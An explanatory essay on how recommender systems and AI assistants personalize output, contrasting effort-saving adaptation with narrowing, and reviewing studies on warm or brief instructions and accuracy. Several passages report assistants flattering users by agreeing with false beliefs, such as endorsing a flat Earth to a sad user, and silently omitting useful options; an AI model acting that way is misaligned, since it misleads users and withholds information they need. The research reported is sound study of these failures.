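# Personalization that saves users effort and personalization that narrows what they see

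## What personalization can change

Personalization means changing a system's output based on data about the individual user. A recommender system, software that selects and ranks items such as videos, articles or products, personalizes when it shows two people different front pages. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini personalizes when it answers the same question differently for two people because it has different data about them. A friendly or terse manner that an assistant has with everyone is not personalization. *Concepts in AI Governance*, a brief from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), calls such traits "personality" and reserves "personalization" for features that adapt to one user's preferences, behavior, history or context.

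Some of this adaptation saves the user effort, and some leaves out options, information or viewpoints the user would have found useful. The two are hard to tell apart, partly because the same mechanisms produce both.

### How a recommender system picks items

A large catalogue holds too many items for a system to examine closely each time someone opens an app, so the system narrows them in stages. In the common design that Google's *Recommendation systems overview* describes, a fast model first selects candidates. On YouTube, this step cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands. A slower, more precise model then scores the candidates and picks around ten to display. A final re-ranking step removes items the user has explicitly disliked, moves fresher ones up, and can add variety.

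X (2026), the social network that used to be Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed along with a description of each step. The system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts from the rest of the network that resemble what the user has engaged with before. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts, posts with keywords the user has muted, and paywalled posts the user cannot open. A model then takes the user's record of likes, replies and shares and predicts, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen different actions. The score is a weighted sum:

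score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … + w₁₅ × P(report)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights that push down posts the user would probably dislike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like has weight 1 and a block has weight −10. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a block scores 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, which ranks it below a bland post with a 1% chance of a like and no chance of a block. A later step lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, and the feed then shows the highest-scoring posts.

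The formula has a term for each action but none for whether a post would tell the user something new. Google's *Scoring*, a companion page to the overview, warns that a carelessly chosen scoring function can favor click-bait or overly long content.

The staged design has been the industry's blueprint for a decade, according to *TGR* (2026), a paper on newer systems that merge the stages. Cutting the list in stages loses information, because an item that an early, crude model discards never reaches the better model later. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model that replaced more than 15 candidate generators, a pre-ranker and a final ranker at the streaming service Yandex Music. The number of active users rose by 1.41% in a live experiment. The model orders items by predicted score, with no re-ranking afterwards. Google places adjustments for diversity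 in the re-ranking stage, so engineers who want variety from a single-model system have to build it in somewhere else, presumably in training.

### How an assistant adapts to one user

Assistants run on large language models (LLMs), AI models that write text in reply to the text they receive. The simplest way to personalize an assistant is therefore to add user data to the question and leave the model unchanged. Sampson and Bogen (2025) surveyed personalization methods in *It's (Getting) Personal*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit. Users can write standing instructions in their settings, for example that they teach chemistry and want brief answers, and the system adds these to every question. It can do the same with a profile, a stored description of the user's traits, circumstances and preferences that either the user filled in or other software inferred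 from behavior. Sampson and Bogen are warier of inferred profiles because the software often compresses behavior into a long string of numbers, which makes it hard to tell which characteristics the numbers represent, let alone give the user control over them.

Several products now include memory, which consists of notes or excerpts from past conversations that the assistant stores and retrieves later. The whole record may be too long to attach to a new question, so a search step finds the parts closest in meaning to the question. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test version in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. A router first determines whether the question calls for memory. If it does, software converts the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, picks the three passages whose numbers are closest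 to the question's, and places them before the question. Some tests also include a profile of ten attributes, such as age, profession, mental health and current emotion.

Nothing in this sequence marks a passage as relevant only to tone or only to content. A retrieved note that the user once lost money on shares can lead the model to soften the wording of an answer about savings, and also to leave shares out of the answer.

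The remaining option is to train something for each user. Developers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen examples, but Sampson and Bogen found that they mostly do so for groups of users or fields of work and rarely for individuals. Methods that require less training may change that. In *Latent Personal Memory*, Das, Amballa and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and learned a small matrix of numbers for each user, which a shared network turns into extra input for each question. On LoCoMo, a test built on long conversations, their method matched the accuracy of LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computation, while training 120 times fewer parameters. Das and colleagues describe the entries of the matrix as interpretable. Even so, a user would need another tool to read and delete what is in the matrix, which they can do directly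 with a written instruction.

### Presentation, selection and stance

Presentation is an output's tone, length, reading level, language and layout. Substance is the facts, options, arguments, caveats and judgments it contains. Personal data can alter substance by changing which facts and options are included (selection) or what position the system takes on them (stance).

A model may mention every option it would have mentioned to anyone else and still give up a neutral stance for one that reinforces the user's preferences. Wang and colleagues call this perspective sycophancy and test for it separately from changes in which options the model selects. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. Recommender systems personalize mainly through selection, since other people have already made the items. An assistant writes each answer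 from scratch, so it can change the wording, the selection and the stance in one paragraph.

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to invest some savings. Without personal data the answer lists six options: a savings account, government bonds, a broad share fund, a rental property, a pension plan for employees, and a special account for people under a certain age. The assistant also holds some data. The user likes short answers, is self-employed, is over the age limit for the special account, and once complained about losing money on shares. It could use the data in any of these ways:

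- (a) It keeps all six options but shortens the answer and uses plain words.
- (b) It drops the employees' pension plan and the age-limited account, which are closed to this user.
- (c) It drops the share fund, because it predicts that the user would dislike it.

Version (a) is harmless only as long as it shortens the wording without removing information. The user reads less and still learns of every option, but a very short answer may leave out the warning that a share fund can lose value.

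Version (c) narrows what the user sees by leaving out the share fund, which is open to them and might suit them. A bad experience with a few shares is weak evidence about a fund that holds hundreds. Even if the user would dislike the fund, as predicted, people often have use for options they dislike. The user also can't object to the omission, because an answer with five options looks as complete as one with six. Changing the stance could do similar damage even with all six options listed, if the answer called the share fund a gamble for this user and a sensible long-term choice for the next one.

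Version (b) is the hard case because it removes substance, as (c) does, but doing so saves the user from reading about two accounts they cannot open. If the stored facts are right and the user has no use for the options closed to them, nothing is lost. But the user may have taken a job last month, or the assistant may have the age rule wrong. The user may also be considering a return to employment, in which case the pension plan would be one of the more useful things to mention. A rule against ever removing substance would forbid both (b) and (c), while a rule allowing any omission that saves effort would permit both.

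Both cases also occur in feeds such as X's, which filters out paywalled posts the user cannot open, as in (b), and gives negative weight to predicted blocks and mutes, which resembles (c).

### Earlier research on hiding and choosing

Designers were working on version (b) thirty years ago in a field called adaptive hypermedia, which studied linked pages, such as online manuals and course materials, that changed to suit the reader. *Methods and techniques of adaptive hypermedia* (Brusilovsky, 1996) reviewed more than twenty such systems and divided their techniques into adaptive presentation, which changes a page's content, and adaptive navigation support, which changes its links. Brusilovsky's "presentation" is broader than the sense defined above. It covers changes of wording, such as the example in *Adaptive Hypermedia* of a medical page that uses Latin terms for experts and everyday names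 for novices, but also adding and hiding whole explanations. *Adaptive Content Presentation for the Web* (Bunt, Carenini and Conati, 2007) came closer to the split between substance and presentation by treating selecting and structuring content as one problem and delivering it to the user as another.

This older work is most useful on how to handle material that a reader probably does not need. Hiding links was the most popular technique for navigation in 1996, and Brusilovsky credits it with protecting users from complexity and reducing the load on their attention. Dimming links reduces the load less, but dimmed links stay visible and still work, which keeps users from forming a wrong mental map of what exists. Some systems applied the same idea to text. MetaDoc, an online documentation system, collapsed basic explanations for experts and fine detail for novices. Either group could open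 the collapsed text, and MetaDoc applied their choices to later pages. PUSH showed only the sections relevant to the user's current goal but always kept the titles of the others on the page.

For the savings question, dimming would add one line about two other accounts, one for employees and one for people under a certain age. The user would still save most of the effort and could spot a mistake. Dimming works less well when there are thousands of omissions, as in a feed.

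Personalization can also be divided by who does the choosing. *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes self-selected from pre-selected personalization. In the first, people choose what to read and avoid. In the second, a website, advertiser or other party tailors the content, often without the user's deliberate choice or knowledge. Other authors call the two explicit and implicit personalization.

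In *The Filter Bubble*, Pariser (2011) gave the worry about system-inferred personalization the name still used for it. A filter bubble is the "unique universe of information" that prediction engines create for each person. In the extract *Cause for Concern*, Pariser argued that a filter bubble differs from a partisan newspaper or channel because each person is alone in it, cannot see it and did not choose to enter it. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues found little evidence in 2016 to warrant the worry, though they thought personalization on news sites was still at an early stage.

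The line between chosen and inferred personalization is not always clear. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues point out that someone who goes to Facebook because it personalizes its feed has chosen to let a system pre-select content. Personalization that a user chooses can also narrow what they see. A user who tells the assistant never to mention shares will get the same five options as in version (c), but this user knows what is missing and can withdraw the instruction.

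### Range and baseline

Range is the variety of options, information and viewpoints a user sees, in one output or over time. It differs from quantity, since ten videos can all make the same argument. Small omissions add up over time. Leaving a share fund out of one answer does little harm, but an assistant that keeps the same note about a user for ten years may leave shares out of every answer about money.

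Showing that personalization has narrowed the range of options requires a baseline. For an assistant, the natural baseline is the same model's answer to the same question without user data. Wang and colleagues use this baseline, and two of their measures fit the savings example. Relative coverage is the number of options in the personalized answer divided by the number in the baseline answer. Useful-item recall is the fraction of the options useful to this user that the answer includes. Suppose that four of the six options, including the share fund, are useful to the user and the two closed ones are not.

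| Version of the answer | Options listed | Relative coverage | Useful-item recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) shorter, plainer | 6 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| (b) closed options dropped | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| (c) share fund dropped | 5 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

(b) scores worse than (c) on relative coverage but better on useful-item recall. Recall seems to be the better guide, but someone has to decide which options are useful to each user. If the user is thinking of taking a job, the pension plan becomes a fifth useful option and the recall of (b) falls to 4/5. Neither measure detects a change of stance, because both only count options.

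Recommender systems have no obvious unpersonalized baseline. A feed without user data could show the newest items or the most popular ones, and the two would differ a great deal. Pariser judged personalized search against the results he says Google gave everyone before December 2009, which were the most broadly popular ones. But a list of popular items can itself be narrow. For someone with unusual interests, a personalized feed may be more useful and more varied than the list everyone else sees.

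## Three views on where the line falls

A designer who wants to save users effort without narrowing what they see needs a rule for telling the two apart. Researchers have proposed roughly three. The first is to adapt only the presentation and give everyone the same substance. The second is to judge each omission by its effect on the user, regardless of which feature caused it. The third is to let users decide what they want to see, including how much variety.

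These rules give different results in the savings example. A designer who holds substance fixed would accept version (a), the shorter answer, and reject both (b), which drops the closed accounts, and (c), which drops the share fund. A designer who looks at effects would accept (b) if the stored facts were right, but would reject (c). A designer who defers to users would accept even (c) if the user had asked never to hear about shares. Few researchers hold any of these positions strictly, and several borrow from more than one.

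### Adapting presentation and holding substance fixed

Kelley and Riedl (2026) state this position as an ideal in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They separate two ways a model can accommodate a user: affective alignment, which covers empathy, tone, rapport and emotional validation, and epistemic alignment, which covers whether the model adopts the user's beliefs and whether it abandons a position under pressure. They write that personalization would ideally change only the affective side, and that the model would stay accurate whatever the user believes. The distinction goes back to a 1955 study by the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard, who distinguished between conforming because we take what others say as evidence and conforming because we want their approval.

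In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) present a test of whether a model can infer from past conversations what style a user likes. They argue that adapting tone, length or formality raises less concern about filter bubbles than personalizing content does, because it does not directly affect the information users receive.

A developer can apply such a rule without knowing much about the user, because nobody has to predict which of six savings options will be useful or decide whether a missing one mattered. An auditor could check compliance by comparing the personalized answer with the baseline. Mistakes also do little harm. If the system wrongly infers that someone likes plain words, that person still gets all six options, notices the style and can ask for a different one. If the system left out an option instead, the user couldn't tell from the answer that it was missing.

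Researchers who would go beyond this rule still treat style as the safest thing to adapt. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) suggest that users could have complete freedom over reading complexity and style, because adjusting these makes a model easier to use and creates few risks for others. They also expect adaptation to help people whom current models serve badly, such as speakers of dialects and non-native speakers of English.

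The results in *APM* itself cast some doubt on the claim that personalizing style doesn't affect the information users get. Spohn and colleagues ran standard tests of accuracy and bias on models with and without style personalization. Their most successful method predicts which style a user prefers and adds a matching instruction. With this method, Qwen-3.5-27B's score fell from 0.810 to 0.705 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and from 0.929 to 0.788 on the age questions in BBQ, a test of social bias. Wrong guesses about users' preferences cannot explain all of this, because the scores still fell by 0.062 and 0.082 when the researchers supplied the true preferences. Spohn and colleagues call the losses generally small, and some other methods raised a smaller model's TruthfulQA score.

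Kelley and Riedl concede that people may interpret constant empathy, validation and hedging as agreement, even where a careful reading would find none. They used simulated users, so they could not measure how often this happens. If this is common, two people could read answers with the same facts and come away with different beliefs.

A strict version of the rule would also forbid some of the most useful personalization. Kirk and colleagues distinguish preference personalization, which covers length, style, complexity and tone, from knowledge personalization, in which the model uses information about the user's situation. For example, a tutor can consider what a pupil already knows, and a legal assistant can consider where the user lives. If the legal assistant ignored location, it would have to give many users the wrong law or give everyone the laws of every place, which few would read.

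Kelley and Riedl's ideal is accuracy regardless of the user's beliefs, which doesn't require the strict version and leaves room to adapt to the user's circumstances. In their experiments, most models giving advice were more likely to question the user's framing of the problem when they had a description of the user. Kelley and Riedl count this as a gain, although it changed the substance of the advice. A looser rule along these lines would let content depend on facts such as age and employment but not on opinions or wishes. It would permit version (b) and forbid version (c), which seems right. Someone would still have to separate the facts from the wishes, and some data mix the two. A user's tolerance for risk, for example, depends partly on income and dependents and partly on temperament.

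Neither version helps much with recommender systems, because they personalize mainly by selecting items.

### Judging omissions by their effect

Every feed has to select what to show, so researchers on recommender systems have mostly asked what effect the selection has. In *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems*, Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018) argue that filtering has no fixed effect on the range of what users see. Designers can build a system that repeats what a user already likes, or one that uses the same data to find opposing views. They focus on exposure diversity, the variety in what people actually select rather than in everything available. For example, some readers of a news site that publishes every viewpoint may still read only one.

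Media policy had long concentrated on supply, and Helberger and colleagues found no agreed standard for how varied a person's reading should be. They treat diversity as a means to an end, so in their view nobody can say how much is enough without first saying what it is for.

People who worry about filter bubbles are usually concerned about democracy, and theories of democracy disagree about what range of views people should see. Helberger and colleagues compared three such perspectives. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) used four models: liberal, participatory, deliberative and, more briefly, critical. Suppose 70% of a country holds view A on some policy, 25% holds view B and 5%, a marginalized minority, holds view C. A news app has room for ten articles about the policy.

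| Model of democracy | What range is for | The ten articles |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | The reader's freedom and self-development | Whatever mix the reader wants, as long as the app does not deliberately exclude a view |
| Participatory | Preparing all citizens to take part in politics | About 7 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C |
| Deliberative | Open-minded debate between people who disagree | Roughly equal numbers, chosen to challenge what this reader believes |
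| Critical | Making marginalized people heard | More for C than its share of the public |

The numbers are a rough interpretation of Helberger, who describes the participatory model as proportional in one place and contrasts it with proportionality in another. But the differences between the models are large enough to matter. Under the interpretation in the table, a feed with seven articles for A, two for B and one for C would satisfy the participatory model but be too narrow for the deliberative one. A simple count of viewpoints would give the feed the highest score, since all three appear.

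The models also differ on personalization. The ideal deliberative feed is highly personalized, because which article will challenge a reader depends on what that reader already thinks and has read. If someone spends all their time on sport, a participatory app might add some political news, while a liberal app would not.

Even a narrow feed can be useful. Helberger gives the example of people who follow one subject closely and become experts others rely on. Members of a marginalized group may need a space of their own to find the confidence to speak to everyone else. Helberger concludes that there is no gold standard for diverse recommendations and nobody can judge a narrow selection of news without considering the values at stake.

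*Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) objects that work on news recommenders relies mostly on liberal and deliberative theory and often ignores agonism, a family of theories that value dissent and conflict in politics over consensus. Helberger and colleagues had included an adversarial perspective of this kind, under which designers would give up neutrality and deliberately favor views that challenge the powerful, but they had trouble finding examples in practice. The meaning of "diversity" seems no clearer inside media organizations. *Diversity of What?*, by Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues, calls the concept ambiguous and reports on interviews with staff at three Dutch public broadcasters and similar bodies about what they mean by it.

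Kirk and colleagues make a similar case for language models, setting benefits beside risks. Adapting a model to a user's ethical outlook respects that person's values but can also reinforce their biases. A model that becomes more useful may also make people depend on it too heavily. They say it is hard to distinguish the benefits from the risks without knowing how, and how much, developers will personalize. They expect more profiling when a system infers traits from behavior, but stronger selection bias when it learns from ratings that users give on purpose. If they are right, asking people what they like does not by itself protect them from narrowing.

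Their practical proposal is a set of bounds in three tiers:

- The law forbids some personalization outright, such as adapting a model to produce incitement to genocide or child abuse material.
- Within the law, each company or developer community sets its own limits. One might allow a model to adopt far-left or far-right values, while another permits only centrist positions.
- Users decide everything that remains, including style and reading level.

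A rule in a lower tier cannot override one in a higher tier. The scheme makes clear who decides what, though its examples all concern things a model might say. Kirk and colleagues list narrow information diets among the risks, but they do not explain which tier should cover an answer that is too narrow because of what it omits.

Judging personalization by its effects works well in the savings example, but it is hard to do in practice. To assess whether a recommender serves individual autonomy, Helberger and colleagues suggest measuring session length, clicks, likes, shares and how often people adjust their settings. Feeds built for engagement are already designed to increase all of these except the last, and a user who never learns that a share fund exists can still click, like and stay. For the deliberative perspective, they suggest measuring how much people engage with opposing political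 views. That is closer to the point, but they admit such ideals are harder to measure than satisfaction.

Theories of democracy are also of little use for questions about savings accounts. Outside news and politics, the standard has to come from the user's own interests, which the assistant may not know, as in the pension plan example, where the user may be about to take a job.

A designer who adds material for the reader's own good overrules the reader's choice to some degree. In 2013, a UK House of Lords committee concluded that efforts to promote diversity should apply only to what the media supply, not to what people consume. Helberger and colleagues answer that some ways of steering people respect their autonomy. They use Hansen and Jespersen's classification of nudges, which are design choices that influence people without removing options. It sorts nudges by whether people can see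 them and whether they prompt reflection or work through habit. For example, a notice telling readers that most of their recent articles came from one side is visible and prompts reflection. Helberger and colleagues reject hidden manipulation even when the aim is more diversity. On a strict reading, that would rule out a feed that moves unfamiliar viewpoints to the top without telling readers.

### Leaving the range to the user

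The remaining view is that selection by preference is the service people want, and that they may choose a narrow range if they like. The best philosophical case for it is in Helberger's account of the liberal model, although Helberger does not rank that model above the others. In that model, citizens have the right to decide what information they need. They are free to read mostly celebrity news, provided they can learn enough to vote and somebody alerts them to serious crises. They may have learned the political news elsewhere, and editors are not perfect judges of what people ought to know. The Facebook user who chooses a personalized feed, in the example from Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, exercises the same right.

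However, the liberal argument holds only if the system responds to what users want, without hidden steering by advertisers or political parties. Users must also be able to look elsewhere and have their privacy respected. Helberger writes that pre-selected recommendations are suspicious from a liberal standpoint, particularly when people cannot learn why they received them or change the settings. The argument therefore supports feeds that users control much more than feeds that merely predict clicks well.

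In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues against the alternative to personalization, which is training an assistant on many people's combined preferences. Developers commonly ask people to pick the better of two answers, train a second model to predict their picks, and use its predictions to train the assistant further. This process averages over people who want different things. In Gârbacea's example, 60% of these people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced caveats, so the finished model gives direct answers, which suit the 40% badly.

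Caveats are part of an answer's substance, so the unpersonalized answer in this example has already left something out. The problem grows with the number of such splits. If preferences on three unrelated matters each divide 60 to 40, only about 22% of users (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) are in the majority on all three.

Cultural defaults can also narrow the baseline. Gârbacea and Kirk et al. both cite a test in which a model, asked what a wedding looks like, described mainly Western customs. The savings answer could have the same defect for a user whose religion forbids earning interest. Its six options include a savings account and government bonds, which this user would not accept, but no interest-free alternatives. A personalized answer that kept all six and added two interest-free products would have a relative coverage of 8/6, or 1.33. Personalization widens the range in this case, and a rule that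 tied everyone to the baseline's substance would prevent that.

Gârbacea's argument that baselines are narrow is stronger than the evidence offered for it. The most striking figure comes from a 2026 paper by Abdulhai and colleagues, which links extensive use of language models to a nearly 70% rise in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. Gârbacea takes this as a sign that training on averaged preferences suppresses diversity of viewpoint. A set of neutral essays does contain fewer distinct positions, but each essay may discuss more sides than a partisan one would. The figure also measures what people wrote, so it does not show that an assistant's standard answer omits options or facts.

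Gârbacea also reports that personalized models beat unpersonalized ones by 15–30% on LaMP, a set of personalization tests. Spohn and colleagues describe such tests as measuring how closely a model reproduces text the user wrote. A model could score well and still leave out things the user needs to know.

Despite the paper's title, Gârbacea proposes limits on individual preference, under a scheme called "bounded personalization" with three categories. Developers can freely personalize style, tone, verbosity, format and the level of expertise an answer assumes. They need safeguards, such as transparency and user control, for value-laden topics and vulnerable users. Factual accuracy and safety-critical information must stay the same for everyone. Gârbacea also wants personalized systems to show people views they do not share, and suggests treating this as a constraint. A system would choose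 the answer y that maximizes U(y), how well the answer satisfies the user's preferences, subject to D(y) ≥ d, where D measures the diversity of viewpoints and d is a minimum. The paper does not specify how to measure D or who should set d, and people who judge by effects have struggled with the same questions.

The categories do not settle the savings example either. An assistant that leaves out the share fund says nothing false and harms no third party, but it changes much more than style. Verbosity and emphasis, which Gârbacea would let developers adapt, can also affect substance, because an assistant can make an option easy to miss by giving it half a sentence at the end.

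The main weakness of leaving the range to users is that they cannot choose what they do not know about. Gârbacea makes a similar argument against unpersonalized models, saying that satisfied users may not realize how much better a personalized one would be because they have nothing to compare it with. But a user who is satisfied with five savings options may also not realize how much better a sixth would be if they have never seen it.

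Inferred preferences are also a poor substitute for choices. Kirk and colleagues decline to claim that personalization gives people what they would endorse on reflection, particularly when the system learns from indirect signals. Gârbacea warns that a system may gradually shape the preferences it appears to serve. If an assistant stops mentioning shares to someone, that person may lose interest in them, and its profile of the person as uninterested will then look accurate.

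The range of what a person sees can also matter to other people. Helberger and colleagues point out that choices about media affect other speakers and listeners, and Kirk and colleagues expect individual biases to add up to a more polarized society. This objection is serious for politics but much weaker for savings, music or restaurants, where a narrow choice mostly harms the user.

### The questions that divide them

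Some of this disagreement is about values, and no experiment will show whether a reader who wants only sport should also get politics. Much of the rest depends on four questions that researchers can test, at least in part:

- Can presentation change alone? If changes in tone or length often alter facts and judgments, developers who want to hold substance fixed will have to check the answers themselves, and the rule loses much of its simplicity.
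- Can anyone measure range? Judging by effect requires measures that detect a missing option or a shift in stance, and that distinguish useful variety from clutter.
- Does personalization narrow what people see, and compared with what? A small loss against a broad baseline would count in favor of fixed substance. If the baseline is as narrow as Gârbacea believes, some users may gain more from personalization than they lose. For feeds, the answer may also depend on which baseline researchers pick.
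- Do controls work? Leaving the range to users assumes that they can find the settings and understand them, and that the system then does as they ask. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, write that tools such as personalized memory give people some agency, but that most users have little influence over how developers design these systems. If few people change the settings, the company's defaults will determine what most of them see.

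## Whether tone and length can change without changing the substance

Telling an assistant to sound friendlier or write less can also change what its answer contains, because the assistant usually has no finished text to restyle, as a human editor would. A designer who means to adapt only the presentation may therefore change the substance too.

An answer can go wrong by stating something false or by leaving out something true and useful. The savings answer would contain an error if it gave the wrong age limit for the special account, and an omission if it never mentioned the share fund. Omissions directly narrow what the user sees, while errors do so when the answer confirms a false belief and the user never sees the correct alternative. Most experiments count errors, because questions with one right answer are easy to mark, so there is less evidence on omissions.

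### Warmer replies

The most thorough test of tone comes from the Oxford Internet Institute. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer, with more empathy, informal phrasing and validating language. They told GPT-4o to preserve the exact meaning and factual accuracy, and checked a sample of 50 rewrites against the originals. They then fine-tuned five models from 2024 on the warm replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

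The original and warm models answered the same questions from four tests. In some prompts the user also mentioned a feeling, a relationship with the model or how much was at stake, and in some the user proposed a wrong answer. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the plain questions wrong, depending on the test, and the warm models did worse on all four tests.

| Questions | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
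|---|---|
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |
| Average over the four tests | 7.4 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User states a false belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |
| User expresses admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |

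An average rise of 7.4 points means about seven more wrong answers per hundred. The rise of 10 to 30 points in the abstract presumably applies to particular models and conditions, since the average for each test is below 10.

The rows on sadness and false beliefs matter most for personalization. In the paper's example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees. Anger and happiness made no significant difference to the gap between the two models. People who choose a friendly assistant may well be more likely to tell it when they are sad, and if so, the average would understate their risk.

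Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks on whether warmth was really the cause:

- **General benchmarks.** Warm and original models scored about the same on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. This makes it unlikely that the training simply damaged the models or removed their safeguards.
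- **Length.** Warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters on average against 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length lowers the effect of warmth only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
- **Cold training.** The researchers rewrote the same conversations in a direct, concise, neutral style and trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. Errors changed by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Training on these conversations, or on restyled replies in general, therefore does not explain the losses in those models.
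- **A warm instruction without training.** Telling the original models to be warm produced similar losses, though smaller and less consistent ones. With false beliefs present, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. The problem is therefore not confined to fine-tuning.

The last check is the closest to what a personalized assistant does. The trained models were warm with everyone, which FPF would call personality. A product that lets one user pick a friendly style typically adds an instruction to the conversation, so the smaller, less consistent effect of instructions is probably the better guide to how that setting behaves.

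Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold and warm replies in the cold-training check may differ in more than warmth. A concise, direct style might improve accuracy by itself. A better comparison would be a model trained on the same conversations with no change of tone.

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues ran that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training set from the same public source with 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as before, and trained one copy of each model on the unaltered replies and another on warm rewrites. They included two newer models, Qwen3-8B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, on the three question sets that both teams used to measure accuracy.

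| Model | Training replies | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | unaltered | −9 | −2 | −2 |
| | warm | −9 | −6 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | unaltered | −9 | −5 | −3 |
| | warm | −6 | −9 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | unaltered | −3 | −14 | −10 |
| | warm | −2 | −5 | −9 |

The average loss is about 6 points with either kind of reply. Shi and colleagues conclude that the loss comes from the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions, not from warmth.

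This result weakens the Oxford finding by showing that fine-tuning on this material can do as much harm as Ibrahim and colleagues attributed to warmth. But it does not explain why cold rewrites of the same kind of conversation left three larger models unharmed. The difference may be due to the size of the models, the amount of training, or the replies themselves, since the unaltered replies came from older versions of ChatGPT and the rewrites from a later model. Neither team trained on a neutral paraphrase by the model that did the rewriting, which would have isolated the effect of tone.

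The reply also provides little evidence about agreement with false beliefs, where the Oxford team found some of the largest effects. On Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test, the three models gave a non-sycophantic answer only 4–6% of the time before any training, so training could not have lowered that score much.

Another of their experiments suggests that warmth does matter when a model is under pressure. Training on a smaller set drawn from the same sources as the tests mostly removed the losses on factual questions. Yet when all the replies in that set were warm, scores on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true, fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. When the researchers matched the tone to the task, with warm replies for emotional support and direct ones for mathematics, Llama fell by 8 points and DeepSeek by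 6, while Qwen rose by 20. This comparison doesn't isolate tone either, because the second version also included firm replies to users seeking agreement. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the title's claim that empathy is not to blame.

Their experiments with instructions also gave mixed results. A general instruction to be warm lowered GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA score from 73% to 62%. The same instruction raised Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, possibly because the long prompt led it to reason in steps. But it halved Llama's score on a test of medical reasoning. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts barely lowered GPT-4o-mini's mathematics score and produced its highest TriviaQA score.

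Neither team trained a leading 2026 model to be warmer. The nearest evidence on recent models concerns the reverse effect, of substance on tone. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 500 multi-turn conversations. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight. It also made seven of them significantly worse at acknowledging users' feelings appropriately, and about half of the new failures were severe. On a smaller set of conversations, two of four assistants still got worse when the instruction explicitly allowed warmth. So tone and substance remain linked in recent models, although this does not show that a warm setting makes them less accurate.

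### Shorter replies

A good short answer leaves out repetition and minor detail, so the user loses little. But in shortening an answer, the model could also drop a warning or a correction, or give a false answer where a longer one would have been right.

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the AI-testing company Giskard, examined the risk of false answers using 876 questions in English, French and Spanish, written from satirical and misleading material. Many had a false premise, such as one that asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the elections. No such plan existed, but a model might name Italy and describe a secret agreement. About half of the questions came with neutral instructions and half with instructions to answer briefly, in several wordings. Three of the tested models, GPT-4o,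 Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged each answer by majority vote.

Instructions to answer briefly significantly lowered resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. The 11 included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B were among the six with no significant change, so neither size nor developer predicts the result well.

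Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, suggests that models told to be brief lack the space to point out a false premise, explain the mistake and give the right information. That explanation seems incomplete, because the judges also accepted an answer in which the model said it knew of no such event, and saying so takes fewer words than inventing an agreement. A request for a few words may instead signal that the question has a simple answer, so the model supplies one. If so, designers might not fix the problem by raising the word limit, which would be enough if the model only lacked space.

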